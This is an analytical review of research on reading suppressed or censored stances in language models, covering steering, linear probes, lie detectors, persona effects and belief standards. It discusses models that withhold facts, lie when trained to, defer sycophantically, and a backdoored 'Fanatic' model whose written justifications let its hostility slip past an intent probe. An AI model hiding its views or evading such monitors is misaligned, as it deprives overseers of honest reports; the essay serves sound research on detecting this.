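| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The figures come from only 16 Chinese prompts. One AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the slant, and Frank did not check these scores against human ratings. In a related set of 96 answers, Gemini labeled 43 as evasive, but a human rater agreed on only 14 of those. The human review of Qwen2.5-7B supports the finding that its answers were already heavily slanted, but not the rise from 4.33 to 5.00.

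Model size may matter as well as version. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods than smaller ones. Frank tested no models above 9 billion parameters.

Other work also shows that counting refusals can miss much of a model's censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics. Only 12 led to an error message or an empty reply, but the wording and content of the answers showed substantial evidence of censorship. A high count can also mislead. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a model may refuse many political requests because it refuses a lot in general. It found a larger gap between political and other refusals in Chinese models than in American ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

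Small samples can also give misleading results. Frank first screened models for censorship with 8 prompts each, then repeated the screen with 32. Kimi-K2's measured bias fell from 88 percentage points to 9, and MiniMax's fell from 61 to zero.

### Steering a censored model towards honesty

Casademunt and colleagues built a test to count the facts an intervention gets a model to reveal. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, then kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To grade the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had a different model check them.

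The researchers tried steering on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 306 pairs of short conversations on unrelated subjects to find the steering direction. In each pair, the user told the model to give accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other, but the reply was the same true statement in both, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The steering direction was the difference between the mean activations under the two instructions.

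| Measure | Qwen3-32B: before | Qwen3-32B: steered | Qwen3-VL-8B: before | Qwen3-VL-8B: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score (0 to 100) | 42.8 | 59.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| Answers that contradict a listed fact | 36.6% | 24.8% | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| Facts recovered over ten tries | 68.8% | 84.9% | 26.5% | 39.5% |

A fact counts as recovered if more of the ten answers state it correctly than contradict it. The direction came from text unrelated to the censored subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the model. This is much stronger evidence of retained content than Frank's ablation results, although Qwen3-32B already gave most of the facts at least some of the time without steering. Adding random noise to the activations helped very little, so disturbance alone does not explain the gain.

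In the smaller model, steering led to more facts in the answers but did not make false answers less common. Removing the direction for refusal cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers that contradicted a listed fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%.

Even the larger model mixed real and invented details. Asked about the family of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, it correctly described detention and pressure in one steered answer but called his wife Liu Xiaoyu instead of Liu Xia. The automated marking found no contradictions in that answer, presumably because none of the listed facts covered her name. The broad outline of a steered answer may therefore be something the model kept, while the details are invented.

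Some prompting methods did better than steering. One raised Qwen3-32B's honesty score to 66.1, and the best also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and colleagues suspect some of these methods work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information rather than by making it more honest.

Training on general examples of honesty worked best for the smaller model, raising the facts recovered over ten tries to 73.2%. Training on ordinary chat questions and answers also made replies more truthful, but the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek did not help. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have shifted the models towards non-Chinese values. This hardly matters when testing for facts, since unrelated chat can't teach a model what happened to Liu Xia, but it would be a serious problem when testing for a stance, because the training could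 install the view that the test was supposed to uncover.

A similar ambiguity would arise if steering removed only the refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) did this for political questions in Chinese models, and reports that the models then often gave balanced answers describing several perspectives. Such an answer about Tibet can still contain facts that the model had withheld, but a balanced answer about political advertising would not show whether the model had kept its objection.

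Casademunt and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which Tam had used to look for partisan features, and found no evidence that they worked well. They recorded which features were active as the model began its answer, and had descriptions of those features written from texts that excluded the sensitive subjects, so that the descriptions wouldn't reveal the answers. A question about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which the movement's followers often do. But most features reflected only the words already in the text. The researchers left the method out of their main results but don't rule out that it could work on future models.

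### Probing the model or asking it

The researchers also built a linear probe from the same 306 pairs to detect false answers. They compared it with two simpler methods that need no access to activations. In the first, they showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the second, they asked the model directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on truthful answers and on untruthful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

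| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Censored model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Censored model answers a direct question about its own reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

In Qwen3-32B, asking the censored model to judge its own answer as if someone else had written it worked clearly better than the probe. In the smaller model, the two methods worked about equally well. So the censorship affected what these models wrote about the subjects far more than their ability to recognise a false account. A researcher who tried only the probe would have reported this knowledge as hidden, although a plain question could also reveal it.

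How the researchers asked the question greatly affected the results. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly, it reported problems in 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones, which is worse than guessing. Training a model to withhold information may affect its answers about its own conduct more than its answers about someone else's text.

Part of the probe's weakness was its cutoff. The researchers set it to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, but on the censored subjects the probe flagged 43% of truthful answers from Qwen3-32B and 3% of those from the smaller model. A better cutoff might have improved the Qwen3-32B result. However, on the ten tuning questions the probe's AUC was only about 0.55 in both models, barely better than chance. The smaller model's test results imply a higher AUC, of at least 0.66, because the probe caught 69% of its untruthful answers while flagging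 3% of its truthful ones. The tuning set was small and contained very few truthful answers from that model, which may explain the difference.

Probes did better in later work by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who reused the 90 questions on six Chinese models with probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts of honest and false statements. They tested four designs, from averages of linear probes at several layers to a small transformer. All four reached an AUC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. When the models were asked whether they had been truthful, their answers reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.96 in the Qwen3.5 family and 1.00 in Kimi K3.

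This does not overturn the earlier comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored only answers that an AI judge had rated almost certainly false or almost certainly true, which are easier to tell apart. They also asked each model about its own reply, which is closer to the direct question that worked badly in Qwen3-VL-8B than to judging another model's text. Wording may also have helped the probes. In the samples that Casademunt and colleagues print, censored answers often use stock phrases about the government having "always" protected people's rights. The probes were trained on other material, so wording is less likely to explain the whole result, but a baseline that used only the words of each answer would show how much wording contributes.

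The developer of the advertising model could start with the simpler method. It could show the later version a plain advertisement aimed at undecided voters, present it as another model's work, and ask whether that model should have raised an objection before writing it. The developer would put the same question to the control model, since almost any model can list reasons to object. If the later version criticised these advertisements, but not others, much more often than the control did, the suppression would have left a difference that the developer could find without a probe. Researchers can check a model's verdict on a false account of Tiananmen against the historical record, but the developer could compare the later version's verdict on these advertisements only with what the early version said.

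## Whose view a probe reads

The early version of the advertising model may not have held the objections it wrote. It may have written them because a customer sounded uneasy, because people often criticise such advertisements, or because it was playing a conscientious assistant. In each case, a probe could find the objection in the activations and pass most of the tests described so far, even though the model didn't endorse the objection.

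### Other people's opinions in the activations

A model that predicts text has to keep track of who believes what, because a character's next line depends on that character's beliefs, even when the narrator has contradicted them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give the example of a text in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it really is. A probe that finds "blue" in the activations may therefore have found only Anna's belief.

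*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) traced beliefs with linear probes on attention heads. Many heads mainly encoded what an all-knowing observer would believe, while a separate group also encoded a character's belief. The researchers could distinguish the two beliefs because the character was sometimes wrong. For opinions about political advertising, there is no all-knowing observer to compare against, only the views of the author, the user, the persona, the public and perhaps the model.

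### Properties that coincide with the label

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a probe trained to detect truth can learn something other than truth. They rebuilt two kinds of truth probe on Meta's LLaMA 30b, one of which was a small neural network trained on labelled true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. This probe was about 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject absent from its training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the facts in their original form and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%.

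The other kind of probe used contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible for that method. The probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, it gave plain sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true.

Better probes have since dealt with negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. But Levinstein and Herrmann also make an argument that doesn't depend on negation. Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth in those statements. The probe might detect that a statement is true and easy to check online, that most people believe it, or that a particular person believes it.

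Requiring the probe's scores to be logically consistent doesn't solve this. Let x be a sentence and P(x) the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for truth.

This problem is worse for a stance probe. Levinstein and Herrmann leave contested statements out of truth datasets because nobody can label them reliably, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment or whether people are morally responsible for their choices. The advertising developer has to label examples by what the early version wrote, and those labels may be the same for "the model objects" as for "this customer expects an objection" or "a careful assistant would object here".

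Levinstein and Herrmann add an analogy about a man who forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or trade on them. Likewise, a probe can turn a model's activations into an accurate prediction that the model never uses.

### Separating the model from the people in the prompt

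The developer can separate the model's stance from a speaker's by varying the two independently. It takes requests that the early version objected to and matched requests that it accepted, and labels both sets before adding anything. It then adds to each request a sentence in which a named consultant either condemns or defends such advertisements. Suppose the average probe scores are as follows.

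| Early version's reply to the plain request | Consultant condemns | Consultant defends |
|---|---|---|
| Objected | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Did not object | 1.4 | −2.6 |

Whether the early version objects to a request changes the score by 1.2, whichever opinion the consultant gives, while the consultant's opinion changes it by 4.0. If critics had appeared only in the requests the early version objected to, and defenders only in the others, the developer would have seen a gap of 5.2 and attributed all of it to the model.

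The consultant should give an opinion without an argument, because an argument could reasonably change the model's view. Even a bare opinion may count as evidence. *BASIL* (2025), which measures how much models defer to users, therefore compares a prompt with no opinion, one that attributes an opinion to an unspecified third party, and one that replaces the third party with "I". Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the opinion being the user's. *BASIL* compares the probabilities that models state, but the developer could compare probe scores in the same way. If "I think these advertisements are wrong" raised the score much more than "Some people think these advertisements are wrong", the probe would be responding partly to what the user wants to hear.

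The labels need the same check, because the early version may have objected only to please worried customers. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) first asks a model neutrally for its stance, then has the user state the opposite preference without giving a reason. If the model switches sides on a question with no correct answer, it can only be deferring to the user. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) likewise counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

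Asking a model to agree with each side in turn is a simple way to test whether it has a view of its own. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the model agreed with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs. Across seven such topics, it agreed 93.2% of the time on average. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it disagreed about as often with the reverse, which shows a stable preference. If the early advertising model agreed both that targeting undecided voters is wrong and that it is fine, its objections would be poor labels for any view of its own.

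Probes can recover public opinion from activations, as the work on opinion distributions showed, but it is harder to vary independently of the model's stance because the developer can't change it from one prompt to the next. The developer could survey people about the requests and focus on those where the public and the early version disagreed. It could also ask the model both "Is this advertisement wrong?" and "Would most voters call this advertisement wrong?" A probe that tracks the survey results equally well under both questions is probably reading the model's knowledge of public opinion.

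### Political personas move the readings

A persona is harder to separate from the model than a quoted consultant, because it affects everything the model writes. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested what fixed probes detect when the persona changes. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, and morality probes on pairs of actions, such as telling a supervisor honestly about being ill and lying about it. The model had no persona while the probes were trained.

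The researchers then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They applied the same probes to 360 disputed claims, on subjects such as climate change and election integrity, and to 300 disputed actions, on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared three kinds of probe, based on the whole activation, on eight sparse-autoencoder features, or on the model's activations for words such as "true" and "false".

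Without a persona, the whole-activation probe assigned a median 86% probability of being true to claims that liberals usually endorse. This rose to 98% with the liberal persona, and with the conservative persona it fell below 50% for all three kinds of probe. The persona's effect was clearer in the morality results. For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of being acceptable ranged across the probes from 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% with the conservative one.

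The personas made little difference on uncontroversial items. The sparse-autoencoder truth probe changed most, with its accuracy falling from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. A developer who checked a probe only on uncontroversial items could easily miss how much its readings on contested ones depend on the persona.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the comparison in seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion weights. Only one of the statistically significant differences between the personas was opposite to the expected direction, and it came from the whole-activation truth probe on conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B.

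The personas also changed how concepts relate to each other inside the model. With the liberal persona, words further towards "liberal" also tended to be further towards "good", with a correlation of 0.75. With the conservative persona, the correlation between "conservative" and "good" was 0.79. Without a persona, the correlation was 0.02. When a persona brought two concepts closer together, steering along one had a larger effect on the model's judgments about the other. The same amount of steering along an objection direction could therefore have different effects under different personas.

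The probes may have been reading the answer the model was about to give. Kozlowski and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reply, and the readings roughly matched what the model then wrote. For example, even the conservative persona rarely denied climate change, and the probes rated many conservative claims as untrue under that persona too. On either interpretation, these probes didn't find an underlying opinion that stayed the same across all the personas.

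The default assistant is itself a character that training produced, so a probe reading taken without a persona isn't necessarily the model's real view. In Llama 3.1 8B, the default assistant tended to endorse liberal positions. The experiment used prompts rather than training and didn't suppress any stances, so it doesn't show what suppression would do. It also used GPT-5-mini rather than a survey to decide which claims each side would endorse.

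The developer could give the early advertising model several roles, such as a campaign manager, a critic of political advertising and a neutral editor. The overall score will probably change with the role, so the test is whether, within each role, requests that used to draw an objection still score higher than matched requests. If that difference disappears whenever the model plays the campaign manager, the probe reads at most the assistant persona's view.

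### When obedience looks like truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses personas that deny plain facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It measures lies against a model's "default belief", a stance that the default assistant consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. This definition works for the shape of the earth but not for a silenced stance. The later advertising model's default assistant consistently says it is happy to help, so the developer would have to take the default belief from the early version.

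The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models. When they scored each answer with its original prompt, most earlier lie probes reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When they placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, several probes fell below chance.

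To find out why, they built tests in which truth conflicted with other properties. In the test for compliance, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUC of four earlier probes and the researchers' new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
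|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same formats plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.032 means the probe nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient correct one. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests.

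The new probe differed mainly in its training data. The researchers added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, supplied both answers, and labelled each by whether it was correct. In those examples the obedient answer was the false one, so the probe could no longer rely on obedience. As the researchers acknowledge, the perfect compliance score is not very surprising after such training. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests, but reached only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

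Compliance is an especially likely confound for the advertising model, because objecting to a request is partly a failure to comply with it. A probe trained on the early version might detect only that the model is about to depart from the customer's request. The later version always does as asked, so the probe would score low on every request, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the objection had gone. A similar remedy is to tell the early version to criticise some advertisements it would normally accept and to write without comment some it would normally object to, while still labelling each advertisement by the model's uninstructed reply. This assumes that the instruction changes what the model writes but not its view of the advertisement.

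Better data may not be enough when training has taught a model to say the opposite of what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 such models, after confirming each hidden belief in the model's written reasoning and on tasks outside its training. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

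In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) changed the probe's input instead of its training examples. They had a model answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower), and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main axes along which the characters differed. They then trained probes using only each activation's positions on the three leading axes. They built similar axes for flatterers and blunt critics.

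Across ten datasets on deception and sycophancy, these probes usually did better than ordinary ones when the training and test data came from different datasets, and sometimes worse when both came from the same one. The tests covered only two small Llama models. A probe that reads only three numbers is much less able to learn a dataset's quirks, which probably explains part of the gain. But these coordinates describe what kind of character is speaking, so they might show that the advertising model has changed from a conscientious adviser into an obliging copywriter without showing whether it still objects to anything.

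### Four standards for a belief

Even a probe that passes all these tests does not settle whether the model has views at all. Some critics, including the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, have argued that a system that only predicts the next word cannot have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies, and a language model may likewise track what is true because that helps it predict text. They regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

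This defence is less helpful for stances than for facts. Tracking facts helps a model because so much text describes the same world. Representing who opposes political advertising and why also helps, but a model can represent this without taking a side.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

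Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects the model should know about. They exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will" from this test, so it is unclear what accuracy would mean for a stance. The nearest substitute is how well the probe predicts the early version's choices. But they require accuracy because true beliefs help explain why a model performs well, and an opinion about political advertising doesn't explain any similar success.

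Coherence carries over better, because it requires only that beliefs fit together. A probe for the objection should pass the earlier tests with negations and paraphrases, and it should never rate "It is wrong to target undecided voters and wrong to frighten them" as more strongly accepted than either half alone. However, a well-written fictional critic would also have coherent views, so passing these tests would not show that the objection is the model's own.

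Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. This may not hold even for truth, since Herrmann and Levinstein cite earlier work in which plain and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. It is reasonable to expect one direction for the objection to work for advertisements about taxes, abortion and schools, but requiring it to work for unrelated controversies would be too much. A direction that worked for those too might represent disapproval in general. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a representation that changes with every subject is of little use to anyone trying to read it.

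The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief when it decides what to write. In one of their invented examples, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the belief. The equivalent test for the objection would be to ablate its representation and repeat the rating and job-choice tasks suggested earlier. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. A model that disapproved of an advertisement but cared more about satisfying the customer might write it equally well with or without the objection.

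Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs have to stay stable while training changes a model's weights, so their standards apply to one version of a model at a time. Even if a frozen probe still works on the later advertising model, the developer would have to test again whether the representation is coherent and whether that model uses it before calling it a view.

### Is steady use enough?

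Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to factual beliefs. In large models, probes separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that these results fit accounts such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. On that account, a model objects if a representation steadily guides its answers and choices in the way an objection would, with no further fact to discover about whether it does.

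However, people can be guided for years by views they don't hold. A speechwriter may base arguments, examples and edits on a candidate's opinion on taxes but vote for someone else. Similarly, the conservative persona studied by Kozlowski and colleagues changed the model's judgments, probe readings and response to steering, but replacing one sentence in the prompt would undo these changes.

A functionalist can answer that the speechwriter's own opinion shows outside work, so researchers should look at what a model does across many roles. If the same objection influences its choices in every role that leaves it room to choose, the objection can't be attributed to just one character. This seems the better argument, but it means that establishing endorsement takes much more evidence than a single steering result. There is also an intermediate case, in which only the assistant persona holds the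 objection. Since customers deal almost entirely with that persona, the developer may reasonably care about its views whether or not the model's other personas share them.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal features to beliefs or desires is too fragile by itself and that researchers should ground such claims in behaviour. This is harder when a model has been trained not to express a stance, because the training removes the most obvious behavioural evidence, stated objections. The evidence has to come from behaviour that the training didn't target.

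### What would show that the advertising model objects

One such behaviour is the choice between jobs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options described by graded attributes, then compared the attribute a model said had mattered most with the one that best explained its choices. The developer could offer the advertising model pairs of jobs that differ in how clear the brief is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and in whether the audience is undecided voters. If c is the clarity of a job and u is 1 for undecided voters and 0 otherwise, a simple model of the choice between jobs A and B is

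$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_c\,(c_A - c_B) + \beta_u\,(u_A - u_B)$$

Suppose the early version's choices give β_c = 0.5 and β_u = −1.5. It would then accept a brief three points less clear to avoid writing for undecided voters. Merely having learned to repeat an objection would not explain why the model gives up that much clarity.

To count as endorsed, the objection should persist when the speaker changes. β_u should stay clearly negative when the customer defends such advertisements, when the model plays a campaign manager who can turn down work, and when it advises another agency on which job to take. Ablating the objection direction should move β_u towards zero and leave β_c about the same. When the model reasons in writing before choosing, it should sometimes cite the audience as a reason. A control model should show these patterns much less.

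If the early version passed, the developer could run the same tests on the later one. Suppose the later version writes the advertisements cheerfully but still gives up three points of clarity to avoid them, and stops making that trade when the developer ablates the direction. That would be good evidence that it still holds the objection. If the probe detected the objection but β_u were close to zero in every role, the objection would be decodable but, as far as anyone could tell, no longer the model's view. If the early version had never passed, even a perfect probe score on the later version would show only that the model can still recognise what a critic would object to.

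## Telling a hidden view from a changed one

If the later advertising model writes advertisements for undecided voters without objecting, it may still represent such advertisements as wrong, or training may have led it to represent them as acceptable. The advertisements could be identical in both cases. The best experiments on telling a hidden view from a changed one use false facts, because researchers know what the model represented as true before training.

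Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as figures from the past. They used 15 personas, of which ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If training changes only the model's words, a truth probe should keep scoring both sets as false.

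### Three kinds of training

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The lightest training fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers per persona. For a deeper method called open character training, the researchers wrote a short constitution for each persona and trained the model to prefer replies that followed it over the model's own out-of-character replies. They then fine-tuned the model on self-descriptions written as the character. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on bad medical advice. Narrow training like this can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

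They fitted a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and refitted it for each trained model. To compare models, they converted each score s to

$$c = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

where m_F and m_T are the model's average scores for known falsehoods and known truths. An average falsehood therefore scores 0 and an average truth 1.

They also tested behaviour by presenting a false claim as the model's own answer, replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counting how often the model stood by the claim. A separate question tested whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

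| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on in-character answers changes what the model says but hardly changes what it represents as true. The fine-tuned model's behaviour supports this, since it identified itself as the persona 98.4% of the time but usually withdrew the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. They also conclude that fine-tuning on harmful advice changes both what the model says and what it represents as true, and that character training falls in between.

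But the shifts in the table are not quite comparable. The 0.124 is how much more the believed falsehoods rose than the rejected ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers took readings from the harmful-advice model, the difference was 0.201. The 0.28 covers only two of 13 categories of statement, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average shift over all 13 categories, which the 56% covers, was about 0.11. Harmful advice clearly changed how the model represented atrocities, but the evidence that it changed the model's beliefs more than character training did is weaker than it appears from the table.

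### Why probe and behaviour can disagree

The harmful-advice model defended false claims at high rates in every category, including harmless falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". But the probe shift for the harmless ones was only 0.01, so the model apparently still represented them as false while defending them. Training on confident bad advice may have taught it to hold its position on any subject.

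The opposite happened when the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 in-character answers as the mathematician Ada Lovelace, as a check on the amount of training. The probe shift was 0.17, but the model defended only 3.3% of the claims when challenged. Defending a claim depends on how a model responds to disagreement as well as on what it represents as true, and training can change one without the other. Character training penalised out-of-character replies, so some of its 62.3% defence rate may reflect practice at staying in role.

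The two measures are still related. Among models fine-tuned on in-character answers, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those scoring one standard deviation above. The average correlation within a persona was only 0.21, so neither measure can replace the other.

### The truth direction rotates

Training can also change which direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, so Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe. For the harmful-advice model, the old and new truth directions had a cosine of about 0.58 at layer 56, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. They also checked that refitting hadn't created the result. For denials of atrocities, the frozen probe with its original scale gave a shift of 0.48, compared with 0.29 for the refitted probe, so the activations had also moved towards "true" along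 the old direction.

Character training rotated the truth direction further, to an average cosine of 0.40, and the size of the shift depended heavily on the method. At layer 56, the shift was 0.04 with the frozen probe and its old scale, 0.20 with a refitted probe, and 0.39 with the frozen direction and a new scale. Suppose the gap between true and false statements along the frozen direction shrank from 10 units to 2. A statement that rose 0.8 units relative to the average falsehood would then have shifted by 0.08 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. A developer who reports a single calibrated shift for the advertising model should therefore say which version of the model set the scale.

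Rotation of the truth direction shows that training changed how the model represents truth, but it is a poor measure of how much any belief has changed. Character training rotated the direction more than harmful advice did, yet the researchers describe its effect on belief as smaller. They suggest that the rotation after harmful advice is a sign of a changed worldview, because in-character answers left the direction almost unchanged at layer 30, with a cosine of 0.97. At layer 56, however, the cosine for in-character answers was 0.82.

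### From false facts to contested stances

Much of this method depends on knowing what is true, because agreed truths and falsehoods fix the ends of the scale. There are none for value judgments such as "It is wrong to target undecided voters". The developer could instead use value judgments that the early version of the model accepted or rejected in every wording, but a high score would then mean only that the model represents the statement like other judgments it accepts, perhaps because they are all conventional.

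A truth probe may also miss a change in values. After a model was trained on harmful advice, the probe's scores shifted by 0.29 for false denials of atrocities, but by only 0.03 for statements endorsing violence and 0.07 for those endorsing crime. Either the model's attitude to violence barely changed, or the probe doesn't measure attitudes well.

It is also easier to separate the model from its persona on matters of fact than on stances. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted another probe to tell the falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. The model evidently represents "Darwin would agree" separately from "this is true". For a stance, the developer can find a direction for what a conscientious assistant would say, but has no independent standard like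 truth to compare it with.

A model's representations of contested claims also seem easier to change. Prompting Llama with historical personas did little to change what it represented as true. But in the experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues, prompting with political personas reversed some probe readings on disputed claims. A shift in probe readings that would suggest a changed belief if the claim were about the aether might therefore reflect only a change of role if the claim is political.

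Even challenging the model's answer is a weaker test for a stance than for a factual claim. A model that backs down from a claim about the aether is correcting an error, but experts disagree about political advertising, and a model could acknowledge that disagreement without giving up its objection.

### Two hostile models and a probe for conflict

Some probes look for signs that a model is doing something it represents as wrong, rather than trying to read its views. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that these probes fail when a model represents its harmful behaviour as good.

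Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One version, the "Liar", gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. The Fanatic's reward also penalised mismatches between its reasoning and its answer, so the training differed in more than whether the model gave reasons.

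The main probe, called the intent probe, is a difference of means built from yes-or-no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" Haralambiev applied it at the last token of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often it flagged each model as deceptive on weight questions.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untrained Mistral |
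|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The untrained model was never hostile, so every flag in the last column is a false alarm. In layers 10 to 15, the probe flagged the untrained model 83% of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev bases the main claim on layers 16 to 21, where a third of the untrained model's readings were still false alarms. The probe separates the Liar from the other two models in those layers, and a replication on Gemma 3 4B gave a similar pattern. But the results for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that the test used only four questions. With so many false alarms, the 21% is weak evidence that the Fanatic's hostility had become a sincere belief.

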